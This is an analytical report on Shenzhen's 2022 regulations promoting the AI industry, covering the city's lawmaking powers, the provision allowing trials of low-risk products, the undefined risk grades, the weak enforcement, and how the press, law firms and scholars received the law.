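# How Chinese and international commentators received Shenzhen's 2022 AI regulations

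## What Shenzhen enacted and why the city said it was needed

The Shenzhen Regulations are a local law to promote the artificial intelligence (AI) industry in Shenzhen, a city in southern China. The Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, the city's legislature, adopted them on 30 August 2022, and they took effect on 1 November 2022. Most of their 73 articles direct the city government to help AI companies with research money, data, computing power, land and customers. A shorter part deals with ethics and risk. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has published an English translation of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry in Shenzhen* (2022), with the city's official explanation of the law.

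Shenzhen is a natural place for such a law. Tencent and Huawei are based there, and when the regulations appeared the city had more than 1,300 AI-related enterprises, the second most in China, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022). The city also has a legal privilege that most Chinese cities lack.

### The power to legislate ahead of the country

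Shenzhen was China's first special economic zone, an area for trying out economic reforms. China Daily reports that on 1 July 1992 the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature, gave the city the power to make laws for the zone. The local laws Shenzhen makes under this power are called special economic zone legislation, and they let the city try rules before the rest of China has them.

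Under the National People's Congress' *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), an ordinary large city may legislate on matters like urban and rural development, conservation, heritage and neighbourhood governance. Its rules may not contravene national or provincial law, and the provincial legislature's standing committee must approve them before they take effect. A statute to build up an AI industry does not fit easily into that list. A zone city such as Shenzhen may go further, as far as its authorisation allows (Article 84). Where its regulations adapt a national law under that authorisation, the adapted version prevails inside the zone (Article 101). These article numbers are from the March 2023 revision; Shenzhen's legislators were working under the 2015 version.

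Beijing keeps several controls over zone regulations. When the city files one for the record, it must explain any departure from higher law. If a zone regulation conflicts with a national law and nobody can determine which applies, the national Standing Committee decides. The authorising body can also annul a regulation that exceeds the authorisation or defeats its purpose, and can withdraw the authorisation if necessary.

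How far a zone may depart from national law is less clear. In *Research on Legislative Flexibility Mechanism*, a 2020 conference paper, Wang complains that the national authorisation never set out its limits. The paper reports the view of Liu Shuguang, a director in the Shenzhen congress's legal affairs apparatus, that any departure must respect the constitution and Communist Party policy, must keep to the purposes and basic principles of national law, and should be something other places could copy. Wang adds that zone lawmakers cannot rewrite the basic systems that the Legislation Law reserves for national statutes, though they may write special rules around them.

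The Shenzhen Regulations reflect Liu's second test. In the Chinese original, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress' *深圳经济特区人工智能产业促进条例* (2022), Article 1 bases the law on the "basic principles" of the relevant national laws and administrative regulations. The Georgetown translation omits those two words, so English readers miss that Shenzhen must follow the principles of national law, which gives it more freedom to legislate than having to follow every provision.

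The Shenzhen special economic zone had held its lawmaking power for almost thirty years when the central authorities directed it to use that power on AI. In October 2020, the general offices of the Communist Party's Central Committee and of the State Council (China's cabinet) issued a reform plan for Shenzhen covering 2020 to 2025. According to Xinhua's *China unveils plan to pilot reforms in Shenzhen* (2020), the city was to "explore legislation in emerging areas", produce results by 2022 that could be copied elsewhere, and offer a national model for institution-building by 2025.

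The General Offices of the CPC Central Committee and the State Council listed 40 delegated matters in an annex, *深圳建设中国特色社会主义先行示范区综合改革试点首批授权事项清单*. Item 21 gave the city more room to legislate and the right to go first in AI, driverless vehicles, big data, biomedicine, healthcare, information services and personal bankruptcy. Other items cover matters such as stock-index futures and ship registration. Item 21 is the only one on AI legislation, and it leaves the content of an AI law entirely to the city.

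### From draft to law

Shenzhen's legislators spent fourteen months on the text. China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) says the draft was submitted on 28 June 2021. Deng, in *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*, quoted the congress's prediction that the law would play a leading role as a pilot for national AI legislation, so the city itself aimed to influence national law from the start.

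The Standing Committee took public comments on the draft from 14 to 30 July, a little over two weeks, according to China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021). By comparison, the Legislation Law requires the national Standing Committee to consult on its own bills for at least 30 days, though that rule does not bind Shenzhen.

The final text omitted some of the bolder proposals. The draft would have set up a fast-track review for testing medical AI products. South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub* reported that legislators deleted it, leaving only encouragement for hospitals to use AI, but Article 46 also encourages hospitals to recognise one another's ethical reviews of clinical trials, with the stated aim of making trials of AI medical devices more efficient. Deng had also reported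 a plan to give AI products priority in government procurement. The final text requires public bodies to "take the lead" in using AI (Article 38) but does not include a procurement preference.

After the vote on 30 August 2022, the Standing Committee promulgated the law on 5 September and posted it online on 9 September. It took effect on 1 November, alongside new Shenzhen regulations on the digital economy and on foreign investment.

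### What the 73 articles contain

The law has seven chapters.

| Chapter | Articles | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General provisions | 1–12 | Definitions, responsible departments, planning, standards, statistics |
| 2. Basic research and technology development | 13–25 | Research funding, laboratories, bringing results to market |
| 3. Industrial infrastructure | 26–36 | Public data, computing power, testing platforms |
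| 4. Application scenarios | 37–46 | Use of AI in government, services and industry; early product trials |
| 5. Promotion and assurance | 47–62 | Land, talent, finance, insurance, intellectual property |
| 6. Governance principles and measures | 63–72 | Ethics committee, supervision by risk, prohibited conduct |
| 7. Supplementary provisions | 73 | Date of entry into force |

The Shenzhen Regulations have fifty articles in the four chapters on research, infrastructure, applications and support, and ten in the chapter on governance. This makes them a promotion law, meaning one that mainly directs government to support an industry and places few enforceable duties on companies. Their typical verbs are "encourage", "support" and "explore".

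Some of the support is specific. The city's science department may let several teams with clearly different technical approaches start on the same project, then fund them according to how they perform (Article 21). The city government must build an open platform for public data (Article 31). The industry department must regularly publish a list of tasks for which the city wants AI solutions and invite proposals from suppliers in China and abroad (Article 43). It must also report publicly each year on how far it has carried out its AI development plan (Article 62).

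The supportive and restrictive provisions are not divided exactly by chapter. Article 33, in the infrastructure chapter, requires anyone in AI research or applications to remove identifying details from lawfully obtained personal data before passing it to outsiders, unless other law provides otherwise. Article 44, in the applications chapter, permits low-risk products to be tried out before official standards exist.

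Article 2 defines AI as "the simulation, extension, or expansion of human intelligence" by computers, or equipment they control, through such means as sensing the environment, acquiring knowledge and making deductions. The 2021 draft had a longer definition that included theories, methods, technologies and applications. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) use a similar definition, in which AI is a system of theories, methods, technologies and applications for using knowledge "to achieve optimal results". Shenzhen's final wording is shorter than the draft's but no narrower. It does not distinguish a simple sorting program from a self-driving car, so any such distinction has to come from the risk grades in Article 66.

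Article 3 defines the AI industry broadly. Besides companies that make AI hardware and software or build systems with them, it covers related industries whose growth comes from applying AI in public services, government and the economy. In explaining this definition, the city said that the national catalogue of industries had no entry for AI and that regions counted AI companies and their output differently. Article 9 therefore requires the city's statisticians to settle on a classification. Estimates in press coverage of the new law varied widely. The South China Morning Post, citing the research firm iiMedia, put China's AI industry at 150 billion yuan and expected it to pass 400 billion by 2025, while Shenzhen Daily put the core industry above 400 billion already.

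The Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology is in charge of carrying out the regulations (Article 6). Eighteen other kinds of municipal department, from public security to statistics, and the city's cyberspace authorities have supporting roles. The bureau draws up the AI development plan and funds companies' AI upgrades. It also does the daily work of the municipal AI ethics committee and receives reports of violations. The bureau therefore promotes the industry and handles much of its oversight, an arrangement that suits a promotion law but is less clearly suited to policing companies. Shanghai made a similar choice of lead department.

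### The city's case for the law

The official explanation is the earliest interpretation of the Shenzhen Regulations. Because it comes from the lawmakers, it is good evidence of what the city intended but no evidence of whether the law would work. The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress sums up the contents as "comprehensive promotion and reasonable and necessary regulation", which limits regulation but not promotion.

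The city presents the law as following central government orders, saying the 2020 reform plan "requires" Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring AI and other emerging fields. That is a rather strong reading of the plan's annex, whose wording offers support and grants rights. The city also wants to become "the world's leading bastion of the AI industry", and expects a law to help by strengthening basic research, speeding up infrastructure and moving inventions into use.

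The remaining reason was governance. According to the explanation, AI had raised problems of security, privacy and fairness, and China had no national law specifically for the AI industry. Shenzhen would therefore use its powers as a special economic zone to regulate the industry locally and "be the first to explore Chinese solutions for AI social governance".

China had no statute on AI as an industry until Shenzhen enacted one, but it already had related laws and policies. The explanation itself mentions national laws and policies on data sharing, data security and privacy going back to 2015, the State Council's 2017 AI development plan, and ethical norms that a national expert committee issued in 2021. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, also had rules on recommendation algorithms in force from March 2022.

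The drafters describe governance that balances promoting innovation with "holding fast to the bottom line", while leaving companies enough flexibility and space to develop. The bottom line is a set of things nobody may do with AI, such as endangering national security, discriminating against users or infringing consumers' rights. For other uses, the city planned to vary its supervision according to each application's risk, setting and reach. The explanation calls this approach "inclusive and prudent", a phrase also found in Article 10 of the law and in the 2021 draft.

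### Whether it was China's first AI law

In its explanation of the Shenzhen Regulations, the city calls them "China's first special legislation for the AI industry", a claim that has been repeated ever since. Shenzhen was the first to adopt such a law, but Shanghai's took effect first. The Shanghai Municipal People's Congress' *上海市促进人工智能产业发展条例* (2022) was adopted on 22 September, 23 days after Shenzhen's vote, and took effect on 1 October, a month before Shenzhen's law.

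The two laws also differ in their legal basis. Shanghai ranks with the provinces, so its congress can pass ordinary local regulations on a wide range of subjects without a zone authorisation. Article 1 of the Shanghai law cites the relevant national laws and administrative regulations as its basis and does not mention "basic principles". Shenzhen's law is therefore the first AI industry law made with special economic zone powers. This is a narrower distinction than the one the city advertised, but no later vote in Shanghai could affect it.

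On 2 November, the day after the law took effect, Shenzhen Daily's *Sets of regulations take effect* (2022) again described it as the first special legislation of its kind in China, although Shanghai's law had already been in force for a month.

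## Permission to test early, and the welcome it received

When the Shenzhen Regulations appeared, the local press led with Article 44, which lets companies try out certain AI products through tests, experiments or pilot projects before China has a standard for them. Article 44 is a single sentence with four conditions, which together leave companies much less freedom to test than the headlines suggested.

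### What Article 44 allows

The product must be low-risk. The law does not define low risk, and the city left the grading of products to later rules.

The product must also have no national or local standard yet. In the Chinese text from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress, Article 44 mentions only national and local standards, while Article 8 also lists international, industry and group standards. A Chinese industry standard would therefore not seem to rule out a trial. Article 8 requires the city's market regulator to build up a system of municipal standards, and a new one for the product would rule out a trial. Article 44 does not cover trials already under way when a standard appears.

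To qualify under Article 44, a product with no Chinese standard must meet "international advanced product standards or specifications", according to the translation by Georgetown's CSET, *Regulations for the Promotion of the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022). This is an odd requirement for a law about new technology, because a product so new that nobody has written a standard for it cannot qualify. The article suits products that have a recognised standard abroad but not in China. It does not list the acceptable standards or name anyone to check that a product meets them.

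Finally, the product must fall outside areas involving national security, the public interest or citizens' personal safety. Because the exclusion depends on the area of use, a program that labels photographs for an online shop would probably qualify, but a version that labels X-rays would not. "Public interest" is the broadest of the three exclusions. Article 71, on explaining algorithms, refers to commercial fields that involve the public interest, which suggests that the lawmakers did not limit the term to government work.

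Article 44 sets out no procedure for trials. It names no agency to approve them and does not limit how long they last or how many people take part. It also exempts no one from liability, so the law's list of prohibited conduct still applies during a trial. The official explanation presents the article as an innovation in "product access", but the text permits trials and does not mention sales. A company does not usually need permission to try something that no rule forbids, so the article probably helps most where an official or a customer would otherwise reject a product because there is no Chinese standard for it.

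Other cities have since drafted wider permissions. *AI立法地方探路* (2026), an article in the state news agency Xinhua's weekly magazine 瞭望, reports that draft laws in Nanjing and Hangzhou would allow trials, within set limits, of innovative technology whose risks are still uncertain. Shenzhen's permission covers only products already judged to be low-risk, which least need a trial to find out whether they are safe.

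### What happened to the medical fast track

Most AI for diagnosis or treatment would not qualify under Article 44 because it involves personal safety. Deng reported that the 2021 draft separately encouraged medical institutions to devise simpler reviews so they could approve AI products for testing sooner. Legislators dropped the proposal, and according to the South China Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China's artificial intelligence hub with special guideline*, the final law "simply encourages" hospitals to adopt AI products such as imaging tools.

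The newspaper's account of what remained omits Article 46's encouragement for hospitals to recognise one another's ethics reviews of clinical trials. In a trial at several hospitals, the second could then accept the first one's review instead of repeating it. The Georgetown translation refers to trials for "registered medical devices", which sounds like devices already on the market. The Chinese term, 注册类, more naturally means trials that a company runs to get a device registered, which is when a delay harms a developer most.

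Article 46 also allows companies applying to register a device to use inspection reports from outside laboratories, provided the national certification and drug authorities have recognised the laboratory. The newspaper did not mention this concession. Both measures could save time, but they are narrower than the proposal Deng described because they cover medical devices on their way to registration, not AI products in hospitals generally. Hospitals can also still require their own ethics reviews.

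### Government as customer and supplier of data

Early coverage also highlighted the provisions on government demand and public data. Article 38 requires government bodies and publicly owned enterprises to use AI early. Such customers give a young company income and a reference to show other buyers. But Article 38 is in slight tension with Article 44. Much government work involves the public interest, so Article 44 may not cover an agency that wants to try a product that has no Chinese standard.

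Articles 29 to 32 deal with public bodies' data and set no deadlines. The city's data department must organise these data for the AI industry, and the market regulator must set common standards so that data from different sources work together. The city's open data platform must have a catalogue of its data and rules for sharing them. Developers are to build products from these data.

Companies that welcomed the promise of open public data in 2022 were still waiting for general municipal rules on access more than three years later. 樊 (2026), in *深圳发布2026年度立法工作计划及重大行政决策事项目录 13件法规草案拟年内提请审议*, reported that the city's legislative plan for 2026 still listed measures on opening public data among the new rules to be written that year. The city may well have released useful data in the meantime.

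The implementation of Article 43, on lists of needed applications, is the easiest to trace. *Shenzhen, a rising pioneer in AI* (2025), a Shenzhen Daily article relaying a Xinhua report, says that by February 2025 the city had published four batches of "City + AI" lists with nearly 200 uses in public services and urban management. It also reports that an AI system in the city's courts covers 95 per cent of civil, commercial and administrative cases. Article 38 calls for this kind of use, though the newspaper does not say whether the courts adopted the system because of the law.

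An unnamed official of the Shenzhen congress's planning and budget committee gave a more mixed account in 瞭望 in October 2026. The official said that six national ministries had only encouraged the regular publication of such lists in 2022, and that Shenzhen made it a legal duty of government. The official credited the law with clear results in government services, city management and the courts. But when the congress inspected how the law was carried out, it found some tendency to stress publishing the lists over using the applications. It recommended improvements, which the official said the city adopted in its later AI policies.

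This is the most useful official verdict on the support provisions because it includes a criticism. The congress wrote the law and had an interest in presenting it as a success, so its criticism deserves more weight than its praise.

The Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress has since tried to spread the opportunities more widely. In a revised small-business law that took effect on 1 November 2026, it told the industry department to give smaller firms priority, other things being equal, when offering chances to test and demonstrate AI.

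### Who welcomed the law

The warmest early coverage came from the city's own newspapers. On 7 September 2022, Shenzhen Daily opened its report with the permission to test low-risk products, drawing on an article in Shenzhen Special Zone Daily, the newspaper of the city's Communist Party committee. When the law took effect in November, Shenzhen Daily praised its "innovative and exploratory provisions" and said that shared computing resources would lower companies' development costs, an argument that also appears in the city's official explanation.

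The September and November reports describe Article 44 in nearly identical sentences, and both rely on Shenzhen Special Zone Daily. They are best read as repeating one official message. They show which provisions the city wanted companies to notice, evidently early testing most of all.

The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, was more independent. In 2021 its reporter Deng wrote that the draft would "turbocharge" local AI development, partly by getting products to market faster. In 2022 the paper said that the law could let Shenzhen take a lead in the national industry, and named early government adoption and data sharing as main features. It also raised two problems that the city's papers left out and that easier testing does not solve: many of China's important AI businesses were struggling to make a profit, and American restrictions were limiting their access to advanced chips.

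Both newspapers reported that under Article 44 a product must be low-risk, lack a Chinese standard and meet international ones, but did not mention that the article excludes areas involving national security, the public interest and personal safety. Their readers would have thought the permission considerably wider than it is.

*China the road to becoming an AI superpower* (2022), from the trade news site Tech Wire Asia, went further, predicting in its headline that Shenzhen would do the most to help China become one. The article's points about government as an early adopter and more money for research closely follow the South China Morning Post's. It also cited a ranking by fDi Intelligence, an investment data service, that placed Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen among the world's top ten locations for AI operations. That ranking came out in July 2022, before the law passed, so it reflects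 Shenzhen's existing industry rather than the new rules. China Briefing's coverage of the draft focused mainly on how it might influence national standards.

The industry said little in public about the law. The South China Morning Post cites the Shenzhen Artificial Intelligence Industry Association only for the number of AI firms in the city, and no named executive's opinion of the law has come to light. The closest thing to an industry view is second-hand and doesn't concern early testing. In the official explanation, the city says that companies and industry organisations generally wanted a proper system of AI statistics and considered the matter urgent.

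Scholars have mostly discussed the law in retrospect. Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, told 瞭望 that local AI legislation in China began in 2022. Discussing the Shenzhen and Shanghai laws together, Wen said that large language models had not yet come to the public's attention and that the aim was to help the industry establish itself. That aim explains why the support provisions take up so much of the text, though Wen was not judging whether they worked.

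### The search for a product

The simplest test of the praise for Article 44 is whether anyone has used it, and no product is publicly known to have entered a pilot trial under it. Trials may still have taken place, since the article requires neither an application nor a public register, and a company could rely on it without leaving any record. Without such records, the city cannot show that the permission has made a difference.

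Self-driving cars have their own rules, though they seem obvious candidates for early testing. Shenzhen's draft rules for road-testing connected vehicles cite a 2021 notice from three national ministries as their basis. Four municipal agencies jointly run the scheme, and companies generally apply through an online platform. Even without separate rules, Article 44's exclusion for personal safety would make it hard for cars on public roads to qualify.

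It is harder to tell whether Article 44 applies to robot trials. Shenzhen Daily reported that in February 2025 a humanoid robot from the Shenzhen start-up EngineAI went on patrol with a police officer at a shopping centre in Nanshan District. If the patrol was lawful, its legal basis was probably something other than Article 44. Although it looks like the kind of public trial that Article 44's supporters had in mind, the newspaper does not connect the two, and police work plainly involves the public interest.

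### Subsidies and company counts

The city has added a good deal of money and other help since 2022. The Qianhai Authority, which runs a business zone for cooperation with Hong Kong, says one purpose of its AI support measures is to meet the requirements of the Shenzhen Regulations.

CSET's translation of these measures, *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone*, gives the terms of the rent subsidy. An AI company qualifies if it started operating in the zone's AI area after 1 January 2023 and has paid-in capital above 20 million yuan. It receives 60 yuan per square metre of leased office space each month for three years, up to 3 million yuan a year, a limit it reaches at just under 4,200 square metres. The capital requirement excludes many small start-ups.

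The larger programme is the city's action plan for 2025 and 2026, which the Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology issued on 3 March 2025. According to the text printed by the technology news site Laoyaoba, the plan aims for more than 3,000 AI companies by 2026, including over ten "unicorns" (private start-ups worth at least a billion dollars). It offers vouchers for computing power, some free computing for small firms and rent-free space in new incubators. It also promises to open at least 100 public-sector applications a year. In its inspection, the congress had criticised the city for publishing opportunities faster than it used them, and this target again counts opportunities opened rather than used.

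The plan does not cite the Shenzhen Regulations. The congress official's account suggests an indirect link, since the inspection's recommendations contributed to the policies that include the plan. Even so, the city could have offered vouchers and cheap offices without Article 44, and probably without the law at all.

By February 2025 Shenzhen Daily counted more than 2,200 AI companies in the city, about 70 per cent above its September 2022 figure. This growth can't safely be attributed to the law, because ChatGPT appeared in the month the law took effect, and the boom that followed drew companies into AI all over the world. Some of the increase may also be firms that subsidies drew from other cities, since CSET notes that Chinese local governments often compete for AI companies.

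The counts are also uncertain, because the city had no agreed way of identifying AI businesses when it passed the law. A company that adds a chatbot to an existing product might count as an AI company in one year's figures and not in another's. Unless both totals used the same definition, part of the increase may come from a change in which companies were counted.

A fairer test would compare Shenzhen with a similar city that had no such law, using the same definition for both. Hangzhou would be a reasonable choice, since it was still consulting the public on its own AI law in 2026. It is also home to DeepSeek, whose models two Shenzhen districts had begun using in their administrations by February 2025.

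## Undefined risk levels and weak enforcement

Article 44 allows only low-risk products into pilot trials, so a company that wants to run a trial must know how the city grades its product. Article 66, which contains the grading system, sets out how the city will supervise each grade but not how to determine a product's grade.

### What Article 66 requires

High-risk applications require advance assessment and risk warnings, while low- and moderate-risk ones require advance disclosure and later tracking. The text from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress does not specify whether the company, a government department or an outside laboratory carries out the assessment. It also does not specify what companies must disclose, whether they must disclose it to officials or to the public, or how long the tracking lasts.

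In *What To Know About China's New AI Regulations*, a briefing from the law firm Arnold & Porter, Schildkraut and Zhang (2023) interpreted the article as requiring a compliance review before high-risk products go on the market. Other products would need a disclosure before launch and monitoring afterward. The two lawyers qualified this reading with "it appears", and the article's wording doesn't support a much firmer one.

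Article 66 gives three criteria for supervision, "risk levels, application scenarios, and scope of influence", and introduces them with "such as", so officials may add others. The law defines none of the three. Risk level is not much use as a criterion because it is what the company is trying to find out. Application scenario and scope of influence are more helpful, but the law has no list of sensitive scenarios or threshold for the number of people affected, so two officials could easily grade the same product differently.

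The city needs to set the boundaries between low, moderate and high risk. The boundary between moderate and high risk determines whether an application needs an assessment. Article 66 treats low- and moderate-risk applications alike, but the boundary between them determines whether a product can have a pilot trial.

Article 66 leaves this work to implementing measures, which the city government must write separately, and the Regulations set no deadline for them. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported that the government "plans to define" the three levels. China's Legislation Law gives state bodies one year to write the detailed rules that a national statute calls for. If the same limit had applied to the Shenzhen Regulations, it would have ended on 1 November 2023, a year after they took effect.

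### The draft's list of risks

The July 2021 draft gave companies more help in recognising risks than the final law does. DataGuidance's *Shenzhen* (2021), a note from a regulatory research service, lists five kinds of ethical and safety risk that the draft would have required organisations and individuals working with AI to evaluate. The final law covers some of these risks elsewhere, often in a different form.

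| Risk to evaluate under the 2021 draft | Nearest provision in the final law |
|---|---|
| AI acts outside the range that people planned, understand and can control | "Security and controllability" as a general principle (Article 63) |
| Abuse and misuse | Ban on using deep synthesis, the technology behind deepfakes, for prohibited purposes (Article 72) |
| Harm to citizens' basic rights, including property and privacy | Assessment of effects on personal rights and interests; ban on violating privacy (Article 72) |
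| Judgements about a particular group that affect fairness | Ban on discriminating against users on certain grounds (Article 72) |
| Damage to social trust and values | Study of effects on social ethics by the municipal AI ethics committee (Article 65) |

The final Article 72 requires organisations to assess possible harm to national interests, public security, commercial order, and personal rights and interests. The draft instead described ways in which AI can go wrong, which made it easier to use. An engineer can check whether a system behaves in ways its makers did not plan, but has no obvious test for harm to "commercial order".

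Removing the draft's list made companies' own assessments vaguer, but keeping it would not have solved the grading problem. The list set out what companies should look for but did not specify how much of it would make a product high-risk, so the levels would still have needed definitions.

### Prohibitions without new fines

The bans in Article 72 apply whatever a product's risk level, so they need not wait for implementing measures. They cover products that endanger national security, the public interest or people's physical and mental health. They also cover privacy violations, discrimination against users, and algorithms that set unfair prices or defraud consumers. The ban on using deep synthesis for "prohibited behaviors" is circular, since readers must look elsewhere to find out what those behaviours are. A final clause forbids anything else that breaks the law or "ethical and security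 norms".

Article 72 sets no fines of its own. It refers punishment and liability to the Civil Code and to laws on national security, personal information and consumer protection. For serious violations, the national Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover. But that law already applied in Shenzhen before November 2022, and the Shenzhen Regulations did not raise the maximum.

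The reference to other laws is also narrow. It covers only violations of "the preceding paragraph", which lists the banned conduct, and the duty to assess risks comes in the paragraph before that. Read literally, Article 72 sets no penalty for a company that skips its risk assessment but does nothing on the list.

Article 71 has the same weakness. It requires providers of AI for public decision-making, or for commercial fields that involve the public interest, to explain their algorithms in a way the public can easily understand. This is one of the clearest duties in the law, but the article does not specify how detailed the explanation must be, when the provider must give it or who may demand it, and violations carry no penalty.

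Article 65 requires the city government to set up an AI ethics committee to oversee companies' ethics. The committee is to work on ethical and security norms, study the effects of data and algorithms, such as those on employment, and publish guidelines, white papers and examples of good practice. It must "assess and supervise" how companies follow the norms. Article 65 gives the committee no power to demand documents, order changes or impose fines, and sets no rules on who may be a member.

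DataGuidance's September 2022 update could be read as saying that the law created both an AI governance agency and an ethics committee. According to the official explanation, they are one body. The city describes the committee as its "dedicated AI governance institution", so its governance of AI depends heavily on a committee with few stated powers.

### Grading a CV-screening tool

Suppose a Shenzhen company sells software that ranks job applicants by their CVs. The software is clearly AI under the law's broad definition. The company wants to know the software's risk level, its own duties and the penalty for getting either wrong.

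Article 66 does not settle the tool's risk level. The tool is used in recruitment, where a poor ranking can keep someone from getting a job, and its reach depends on how many employers buy it. Both facts suggest more than a low risk. Xu and Zhang (2024) point out in *人工智能立法*, a Chinese study of the European Union's AI Act, that the Act treats systems for assessing people in employment as high-risk. That classification has no force in Shenzhen, though it might influence an official there. The company and an official could reasonably disagree, with the company calling the tool moderate-risk and the official calling it high-risk.

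The classification matters because a high-risk tool needs an assessment before use, while a moderate-risk one needs only disclosure and tracking. A cautious company might do all three, but it would still have to guess who should carry out the assessment and where to send the disclosure.

Some duties apply whatever the tool's risk level. The company must assess the tool's possible effects on personal rights and interests (Article 72), write ethical and security norms into its professional code, and teach staff about the risks and the law (Article 69). Whether it must explain the ranking algorithm under Article 71 depends partly on the customer. If a government department uses the tool to choose staff, the ranking probably counts as public decision-making, but if the customer is a private shop, the company must decide whether recruitment involves the public interest.

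The ban on discrimination protects "users", but the user of a CV-screening tool is normally the employer, while the person at risk is the applicant. The English translation lists race, gender, nationality, ethnicity and religious belief as grounds but omits age, so it is unclear whether the ban would cover a tool that marks down older applicants. Schildkraut and Zhang add "other factors" in their joint summary of the Shenzhen and Shanghai bans, which suggests a more open list.

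The Shenzhen Regulations state no penalty for choosing the wrong risk level. If the hiring tool misuses applicants' data, the company could be fined under the personal information law. If the tool discriminates, it is less clear which law would penalize the company, because Article 72 does not mention employment law and a job applicant is not ordinarily a consumer. National employment law still applies, but its duties fall mainly on employers and job agencies rather than software suppliers. If the tool works online, the national CAC rules on recommendation algorithms may matter more to the company than Article 66, since they cover systems that rank or select information.

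### What lawyers and scholars said

Commentators noticed the missing definitions early, but mostly reported them without complaint. China Briefing's *AI in China*, a 2022 guide for investors, said the city would write the risk classification separately. Although those rules did not yet exist, the guide optimistically predicted that risk-based management "will facilitate innovation in the sector". *AI initiatives in China*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, also described the law favourably, crediting it with "an innovative product access system".

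Schildkraut and Zhang were more careful. In April 2023, more than five months after the law took effect, they wrote that it "remains to be seen" which products Shenzhen and Shanghai will count as high-risk, and they expected the two city governments to fill in many of the details later. This reads more as advice to companies about an open question than as an attack on the law. They also thought that non-binding national ethics guidance would probably shape the cities' rules.

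Xu and Zhang's criticism is stronger, but it is aimed at national regulation. They argue that China's rules on recommendation algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI deal with grading only briefly and do not provide a grading system for AI as a whole. The state has introduced filing, risk assessments and audits for algorithms, but Xu and Zhang say grading becomes a formality without standards for sorting the algorithms.

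They do not discuss Shenzhen, so applying their argument to it is an inference. Article 66 does better on one point, because it covers AI applications in general instead of one technology at a time, but it does no better on standards, because it gives no test for telling the risk grades apart.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues give the harshest judgement of local AI rules in *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, a January 2025 paper. They say that such rules typically repeat existing provisions and mainly promote regional development, "without introducing new legal norms". The only local law they name in that passage is Shanghai's. Their claim plausibly includes Shenzhen's regulations, but they do not test it on the Shenzhen text.

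Much of Article 72 supports them. The CAC's recommendation rules already prohibited using personal data to charge people different prices, and national law protected privacy. Articles 65, 66 and 71 fit the claim less easily. Article 65 requires the city to create a new body, and Article 66 requires it to supervise every kind of AI according to risk. Article 71 places a duty on providers that covers algorithms in public decision-making, whether or not they process personal data.

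The claim is too broad if it includes Shenzhen, because these are new rules on paper. It is closer to the truth about what companies face in practice. Article 66 gives companies little to follow until the city writes the implementing measures. Companies can follow Article 71 now, but they risk no specific penalty if they ignore it.

Morrison Foerster, another law firm, does name Shenzhen. Its online guide to Chinese AI law, updated in autumn 2026, describes the Shenzhen and Shanghai regulations and other local policies as "essentially strategic papers and action plans". This fairly describes most of the 73 articles, but it understates the legal status of the rest. The Chinese legal database copy of the law from the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress classifies it as a special economic zone regulation. The law also forbids companies to discriminate against users, which a plan would not normally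 do.

### The case for leaving the levels open

Before most of these comments appeared, the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress had said in its official explanation that it wanted to leave the industry flexibility and space. It did not specifically defend the missing risk levels, but its stated aim suggests that the lawmakers meant to keep the rules loose.

There is a good argument for defining the risk levels in implementing measures, which the city can revise without asking its legislature to amend the law. Xu and Zhang criticise the EU for fixing risk categories too rigidly and argue that China should judge each application in context, based on factors such as the number of people affected, the maturity of the technology and the likelihood of an accident. They suggest that self-driving systems might start as high-risk and move to low-risk as the technology and roads improve.

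This argument supports flexible measures, but it doesn't support having none. An open definition gives officials flexibility but leaves a company planning a product mostly with uncertainty. The company may still prefer that to a strict rule, particularly if it expects nobody to enforce the article. People affected by the product have less reason to be content, because they can't tell what checks it should have passed.

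### The record by late 2026

Chinese-language web searches in December 2026 found no implementing measures for Article 66, no sign of the municipal AI ethics committee, and no published report of the city congress's inspection of the law. The searches did not cover news archives or official penalty records.

The result is fairly good evidence that the city had not issued the measures, because companies would need to read the rules to follow them. It is weaker evidence that the committee did not exist, because it could operate inside the government without a website. But Article 65 requires the committee to publish guidelines and white papers, and after four years of work some of these should be public.

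No enforcement case under the Shenzhen Regulations is publicly known either, but officials may still have punished conduct that the law forbids. Article 72 refers officials to other laws for penalties, so a decision against a Shenzhen AI company might cite only the personal information or consumer law, and even a thorough search of penalty records could miss it.

Companies cannot find out how Shenzhen will grade the risk of their AI products, but the city has written much more detailed rules for awarding subsidies. In 2026 the Municipal Bureau of Industry and Information Technology revised its operating procedure for AI subsidies, which uses the same definition of AI as the Shenzhen Regulations. The bureau approves an application only after a paperwork check, expert review, a special audit, an on-site inspection and public notice.

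National rules now also address the area that Shenzhen assigned to its ethics committee. In April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other departments issued trial measures on ethics reviews for AI research and development. According to CADE's *China introduces trial ethics rules for AI research and development*, the measures apply to work that may pose risks to human rights, public safety, health or the environment. The earlier draft, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*, required technology companies, universities and other AI developers to set up ethics review committees or pay outsiders to do the reviews. A Shenzhen company could have its own committee while the city still lacked the one that Article 65 requires.

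## Whether the regulations mattered beyond Shenzhen

Some foreign observers expected the Shenzhen Regulations to matter nationally even before the city published the full draft. In July 2021, China Briefing wrote that Shenzhen's AI policies "may prove influential in setting standards across the rest of China", citing the city's leading position in the industry. OpenGov Asia, a news site about government technology, printed the same forecast in almost the same words, so the two articles count as one opinion.

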